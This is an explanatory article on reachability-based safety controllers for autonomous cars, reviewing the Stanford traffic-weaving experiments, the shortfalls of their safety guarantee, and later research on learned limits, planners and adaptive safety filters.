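This is the best evidence that the constraint achieves most of the safety benefit of switching with much less discomfort. But Leung and colleagues mention only "multiple" trials and report no collision rate, so the small differences could be due to chance. Both safety scores depend on V, the number the two safety controllers are designed to protect, so a count of collisions or near misses would have been a more independent test. V fell below zero under all three controllers, although in theory this should not happen with either safety controller.

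The researchers then replaced the virtual car with a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled car, fitted with a mast that X1's laser sensors could detect. X1 now had to estimate the other car's position, speed and acceleration from sensor readings. The average speed was about 4 m/s, close to the small car's limit with its mast in the track's crosswinds. In the run they illustrate, the small car nudged toward X1, which swerved gently away. Leung and colleagues call these results preliminary. The results show that the controller can work with imperfect measurements, but not at what speed or level of error it would stop working.

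### Other cars and walls

In the simulated collision described earlier, the simpler controller assumed that the human car would hold its heading and speed, and limited how far sideways the robot car could go. It avoided the edge of the road the same way the reachability-based controller did, so the difference in outcome came from how they handled the human car.

In some of the faster trials on X1, the new controller made the car swerve smoothly but completely out of its lane. A real road might have a concrete barrier there, so Leung and colleagues simulated two ways to account for a wall. In these simulations the human car stayed in its lane, but the cars started inside the backward reachable set, so the robot car swerved as soon as it began to drive itself.

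One method used a second reachability table for the robot car and the wall. The table needed only five variables because the wall doesn't move and the car's position along it doesn't matter. Computing it took about 40 minutes. The constraint turned on only when the car had almost no way left to avoid the wall, so the car braked nearly to a stop and then steered as sharply as it could.

The other method limited the car's sideways position throughout the two-second horizon. The car started correcting its path earlier and returned smoothly to the road. Without any wall constraint, the car left the road on one side, then overshot the boundary on the other as it moved quickly toward its target lane.

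Leung and colleagues concluded that reachability suits moving cars but not walls. A human driver might do many things over the next two seconds, so a fixed limit for that whole period would have to rely on a guess or allow for every possibility. A wall doesn't move, so the controller can plan around it from the start.

Adding a wall also weakens the guarantee about the human car. Leung and colleagues computed the table for the two cars assuming that the robot car has room to swerve, and a wall may take that room away. They could in principle have calculated V for both cars and the wall together, but this would have added two variables, the robot car's distance from the wall and its heading relative to the wall. They judged a larger table impractical to compute, even in advance.

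## Where the guarantee fell short, and how later work responded

In the trials on X1, V fell below zero even under the two controllers designed to prevent it. Leung and colleagues report that this happened in every case, both in simulation and on the real car, though "every" may be slightly too strong because they also describe one simulated encounter as staying outside the unsafe set. The robot car still avoided collisions, but while V was negative it depended on the human car not making the worst possible move.

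### Steering takes time

The table of V values assumes that the robot car can set any steering angle instantly. X1's steering turns at about 20 degrees per second, so going from full left to full right takes nearly two seconds. Going from straight ahead to full lock takes about 0.9 seconds, during which a car at 8 m/s travels about 7 meters.

A delay in braking would cause the same kind of error. In the earlier example, the robot car follows at 12 m/s behind a human car at 8 m/s and needs a gap of 6.7 meters. If its brakes take half a second to respond, it travels another 6 meters before slowing, so it needs 12.7 meters. At a gap of 10 meters, a table that ignores the delay gives V = 3.3, but the true value is −2.7. The controller would turn on its safety constraint far too late, when the gap had shrunk to about 6.75 meters.

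The controller can violate the safety constraint at a penalty, and it replaces a curved boundary with a straight line. These approximations can't fully explain the problem, because the switching controller uses neither and had the same problem. Leung and colleagues mainly blame the missing steering delay and add that the coarse grid may have contributed. They didn't recompute V with the delay included, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

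The simplest fix would be to add the robot car's steering angle as an eighth variable, and perhaps the human car's turning rate as a ninth. With nine values for each, the table would grow from 10 million points to 90 million with one added variable or 808 million with both. If computing time grew in proportion, the original 70 hours would become 26 days or nearly eight months.

V also depends on the assumption that both cars have the same capabilities. If the human car could brake at 8 m/s² instead of 6, it would stop in 4 meters and the gap needed would rise from 6.7 to 8 meters, even with no delay. A nearby wall weakens the guarantee further, because the table for the two cars doesn't include it.

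### Why a larger buffer doesn't solve the problem

An obvious response is to turn on the constraint earlier. In one trial, V fell from about 0.5 to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second. At a steady rate over 0.3 seconds, V would have passed through the 0.05-meter buffer in about 0.02 seconds, or two control steps, during which the steering can turn by less than half a degree.

Leung and colleagues estimate that a buffer above 0.5 might give the steering enough time. But V is already about 0.5 when the two cars start side by side, so the constraint would be active from the start, and the robot car could not complete the weave even if the other driver were considerate.

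Even the 0.05-meter buffer was sometimes too cautious. A human car that stayed in its lane, but slightly toward the robot car's side, could make the robot car swerve out of its own lane. The table assumes a worst-case driver and also assumes that the human car can change the curvature of its path instantly, which no real car can do. The researchers accepted the second assumption because it was cautious and required one fewer variable.

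The table's assumptions are therefore too optimistic about the robot car and too pessimistic about the human car. Changing the buffer can't correct both errors, because a larger buffer causes more unnecessary swerves and a smaller one leaves less time to react.

Leung and colleagues also question whether V should measure distance once a collision can no longer be ruled out. For a given overlap between the cars, V is the same at any speed. On crowded roads, where guaranteeing safety may be impossible, they suggest basing V on the collision's severity, for example its kinetic energy. The controller would then choose a slower impact or a glancing blow over a more severe collision.

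### What to assume about other drivers

The worst-case assumption gives the strongest guarantee. It covers careless and malicious drivers alike and needs no data about either. But under this assumption, the robot car must treat an ordinary driver in the next lane as someone who might steer into it at any moment. Assuming narrower limits on drivers' behavior lets the robot car drive more normally, but the guarantee no longer holds when someone exceeds those limits.

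Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts*, show that many existing safety rules differ mainly in their assumptions about how the cars will behave. They express each rule as a version of the same reachability game. A rule that keeps two cars' forward reachable sets from overlapping, for example, assumes that both cars try to collide. NVIDIA's Safety Force Field assumes that each car chooses only among maneuvers that bring it to a stop, and checks whether any pair of those maneuvers would cause a collision. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, proposed in 2017, assigns each car a fixed deceleration, so neither has a choice.

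This comparison makes the assumptions easier to change, but it doesn't determine which one is right, and the researchers don't claim that it does. In one of their examples, a car merges in front of a faster car already in the lane. They reduce the steering and acceleration that the faster car might use, since its driver has less responsibility for avoiding the merging car, and this substantially changes the unsafe set. They chose these limits by hand but proposed learning them from data. They also warned that recorded trajectories may not be enough, because a recording doesn't show what else a driver could acceptably have done.

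Li, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving*, had already used predictions to narrow the limits. They sorted recorded driving into six modes, such as braking, turning left and driving around a roundabout, and computed a separate table for each. The robot car uses the table for the mode it predicts, and a worst-case table when no mode fits. In simulations at an intersection and a roundabout, it deviated less from its planned path than a worst-case controller did in five of six cases. In the sixth, it reached a curb while avoiding the other car, and the separate curb controller pushed it farther off course. Its largest deviation in that case was four times that of the worst-case controller.

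The human car in those simulations followed its predicted path exactly, so the tests didn't include the main danger, a wrong prediction. Li and colleagues calculate the probability that the guarantee holds by multiplying the probability of the predicted trajectory by the probability that it belongs to the chosen mode. If these were 90% and 80%, the result would be only 72%.

### Learning the limits from safe driving

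In *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations*, Leung, Veer and colleagues (2022) learned limits that depend on the cars' positions and motion rather than on a predicted maneuver. They assumed that reasonable drivers avoid situations where a collision becomes unavoidable. If so, recordings of safe driving should show how quickly people are willing to approach another car.

The method starts with a measure of separation between the cars:

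b = Δx² / 5.4² + Δy² / 2.4² − 1

Here Δx and Δy are the distances between the cars along and across the road, in meters. b is zero on an ellipse around the car and negative inside it. A simple limit would be ḃ ≥ −pb, which reduces how fast b can shrink as the cars get closer. If b were the distance between the cars and p were 0.5 per second, a driver could close in at 10 m/s from 20 meters away but only at 2 m/s from 4 meters away.

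Drivers control acceleration and steering, which affect b only through its second derivative, so the actual limit has another term:

b̈ + (p₁ + p₂)ḃ + p₁p₂b ≥ 0

The researchers train p₁ and p₂ to fit the recorded actions as tightly as possible. The training objective penalizes very large values because they would permit almost any action. This form of limit is a high-order control barrier function. The researchers can fit it using only examples of safe driving, which helps because collisions are rare and collecting examples of them would be impractical.

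The examples came from the 2018 traffic-weaving recordings. The researchers treated the other driver's controls as unknown, as they would be on the road. They trained another CVAE to predict those controls and assumed the worst value within three standard deviations of the predicted mean.

Leung and colleagues then put the learned limit into the reachability game. The human car may act as dangerously as it can, provided it leaves the robot car at least one action that satisfies the limit. In the ordinary game, the car that moves second has the advantage because it can respond to the first. They proved that the shared limit gives the advantage to the car that moves first, because the second must choose an action that satisfies the limit given the first car's move. To keep the analysis cautious, they therefore let the human car move first.

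They compared the result with three other assumptions, looking two seconds ahead at speeds of 15 to 30 m/s. The table shows the percentage of grid points classified as unsafe under each assumption, and how the classifications differ from the worst case.

| Assumption | Unsafe | Unsafe only in the worst case | Unsafe only under this assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst case | 10.92% | – | – |
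| Learned limit | 9.77% | 1.30% | 0.15% |
| Both cars brake fully | 11.92% | 1.52% | 2.52% |
| Both cars hold their velocity | 12.22% | 1.49% | 2.79% |

The learned limit reduces the unsafe region by about a tenth on average. The last two assumptions produce larger unsafe regions than the worst case because they also fix what the robot car does, so it can't swerve to avoid a collision. Some situations show larger differences than the average. In one illustrated example, the worst-case method classifies cars traveling alongside in neighboring lanes as unsafe, while the learned limit gives a much narrower unsafe region.

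The researchers also calculated V for recorded traffic on the US 101 highway in Los Angeles. Because the recordings contain no collisions, the researchers expected every moment to count as safe. The lowest V was −0.38 under the worst-case assumption and −0.37 under the learned limit, and the fifth percentiles were 0.24 and 0.23. The median rose only from 4.04 to 4.17. The learned limit made almost no difference in the closest encounters, where unnecessary interventions are most likely. Recordings without collisions also can't be used to test whether the learned limit would miss a real danger, and the researchers did not use it to control a car.

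Leung and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee no longer holds if a driver exceeds the learned limit. They suggest adding a detector for unusual behavior, but it would have to identify such a driver in time. A safety check based on the weaving recordings could also miss the same rare behavior as the planner, which learned from the same data.

### Using V in the planner too

If the planner doesn't take V into account, it can drive the car into a position where the controller has no good maneuver left. The 2020 follow-up *Infusing Reachability-Based Safety into Planning and Control for Multi-agent Interactions* gives the example of a robot car with other cars on all sides, where any neighbor that swerves can cause a collision. A separate V for each neighbor doesn't fully capture this danger, because each is computed as if the space on the other side were free.

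The follow-up added the lowest V among the neighboring cars to the planner's reward, with a weight of 10%. The controller then chose an action that satisfied the safety constraints for all threatening cars, or violated them as little as possible. The researchers tested the combination in 20 simulated 30-second drives among 100 other cars, with a planner designed to weave through traffic at high speed.

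The time to collision (at the cars' current speeds) was at least three seconds in 50.2% of samples with neither addition. Adding V to the planner raised this to 95.6%, and adding the controller as well raised it to 99.9%. Average speed fell from 28.1 to 22.0 m/s. The controller intervened in 18.1% of samples with V in the planner, compared with 63.2% without it. The other cars followed standard traffic models and did not try to cause crashes, so the drives tested how the system handled dense traffic more than how it handled hostile drivers.

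*DualShield* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines the same two uses of V with a diffusion planner, which starts with random control sequences and gradually refines them into a plan. At each refinement step, the planner samples 2,000 sequences and gives more weight to those with better scores. A sequence's score is worse if it enters states where V is negative. A filter then changes the plan's first action as little as possible to satisfy a gradual limit on how fast V can fall, like the one Borquez and colleagues recommended in 2023.

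The researchers simulated U-turns in front of two human cars at one-quarter scale. In each trial, the program randomly made the human cars cooperative, oblivious or adversarial. An adversarial car accelerated as hard as it could to take the right of way. The planners predicted only that the human cars would hold their velocity. Each planner completed 100 trials.

| Planner | Completed the turn | Collided | Time to complete | Computing time per step |
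| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DualShield | 100% | 0% | 4.7 s | 0.78 s |
| Diffusion with a distance penalty | 90% | 10% | 4.3 s | 0.41 s |
| Random sampling with V | 80% | 0% | 7.4 s | 0.24 s |
| Conventional MPC | 0% | 0% | – | 0.38 s |

The comparison with the other diffusion planner suggests that V can compensate for a poor prediction without adding much computing time. But V assumed that human cars could turn at no more than 10 degrees per second, only a sixth of the robot car's limit, and the adversarial cars attacked by accelerating, which V already allowed for. The guarantee would not have covered a driver who swerved sharply. The model also lets the robot car change its turning rate instantly, the same kind of error that made V unreliable on X1. And since the planner works in steps of 0.1 seconds, DualShield would have to be about eight times faster to run in real time.

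### Reacting earlier and adapting to the road

Two papers from autumn 2026 address the original controller's weaknesses more directly. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) replaces the fixed buffer with one that depends on the situation. The filter turns on in any state from which the worst possible planned action could take the car into the unsafe set before the next control update.

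In the braking example, suppose the robot car could be accelerating at 3 m/s² when the human brakes fully. V would fall by 18 centimeters in one 0.01-second control step, so the filter would have to turn on at about V = 0.18 instead of 0.05. Where V can't fall as fast, the filter could turn on at a lower value.

Borquez tested the method on a simulated robot moving at 0.3 m/s among fixed obstacles, with 0.1 to 0.4 seconds between updates. The ordinary filter kept the robot safe in 5 to 11 of 100 runs, and the filter that activates one update earlier did so in 67 to 86. Borquez attributes the remaining failures to V, which assumes that the robot can correct its course continuously. Modeling and measurement errors did not contribute, because the simulation had neither. Activating the filter one update earlier also wouldn't make up for steering that takes most of a second to respond.

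*Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) includes that delay. John Talbot, who worked on the Stanford controller, is a co-author. The model has eight variables, including the current steering angle and drive force, and its controls are the rates at which these two change. The steering needs about 1.8 seconds to go from one limit to the other, and V now accounts for this.

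A neural network replaces the table, which makes eight variables manageable. Its inputs also include the shape of the road ahead and the surface friction. Friction changes which states are safe. If a slippery road halved both cars' braking in the earlier example, the gap needed would double to 13.3 meters, and a table computed for a dry road would overestimate V.

The filter compares 129 possible actions and, among those that keep V high enough, applies the one closest to the driver's command. In simulation, it kept the car within the boundaries of 11 tracks that were not in the network's training data, across the full range of friction tested. Its intervention rate was within 1.2 percentage points of the rates for networks trained specifically for those tracks. The researchers then tested it on a full-size car near the limit of its tires' grip, with accelerations of up to about 0.99 g. The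 car stayed within its boundaries in every session, both under an automated racing controller and with a professional driver who was told to approach the edge.

This is stronger evidence than the 2020 tests that a reachability filter can work with real steering, but the problem is easier in one respect because the filter keeps a car between fixed boundaries, with no other driver. The network only approximates V, so Sahin and colleagues describe it as uncertified and rely on test results instead of a proof. To apply the filter to traffic weaving, they would have to add the human car's position and motion, and again decide what its driver might do.

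### NVIDIA's two driving systems

Pavone's other employer, NVIDIA, also pairs a learned driver with a separate safety system. The company describes its DRIVE AV software as two stacks that run in parallel. In one, an end-to-end model trained to turn sensor data into a driving plan does the main driving. The other is a classical stack of separately engineered components that provides redundancy and safety limits.

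At the CES trade show in January 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that an evaluator decides which stack should drive. The learned model drives when the evaluator is confident that the model can handle the situation safely, and otherwise the classical stack takes over. This design is closer to switching than to the Stanford controller, and it makes safety depend on the evaluator detecting in time that the learned model can't handle the situation.
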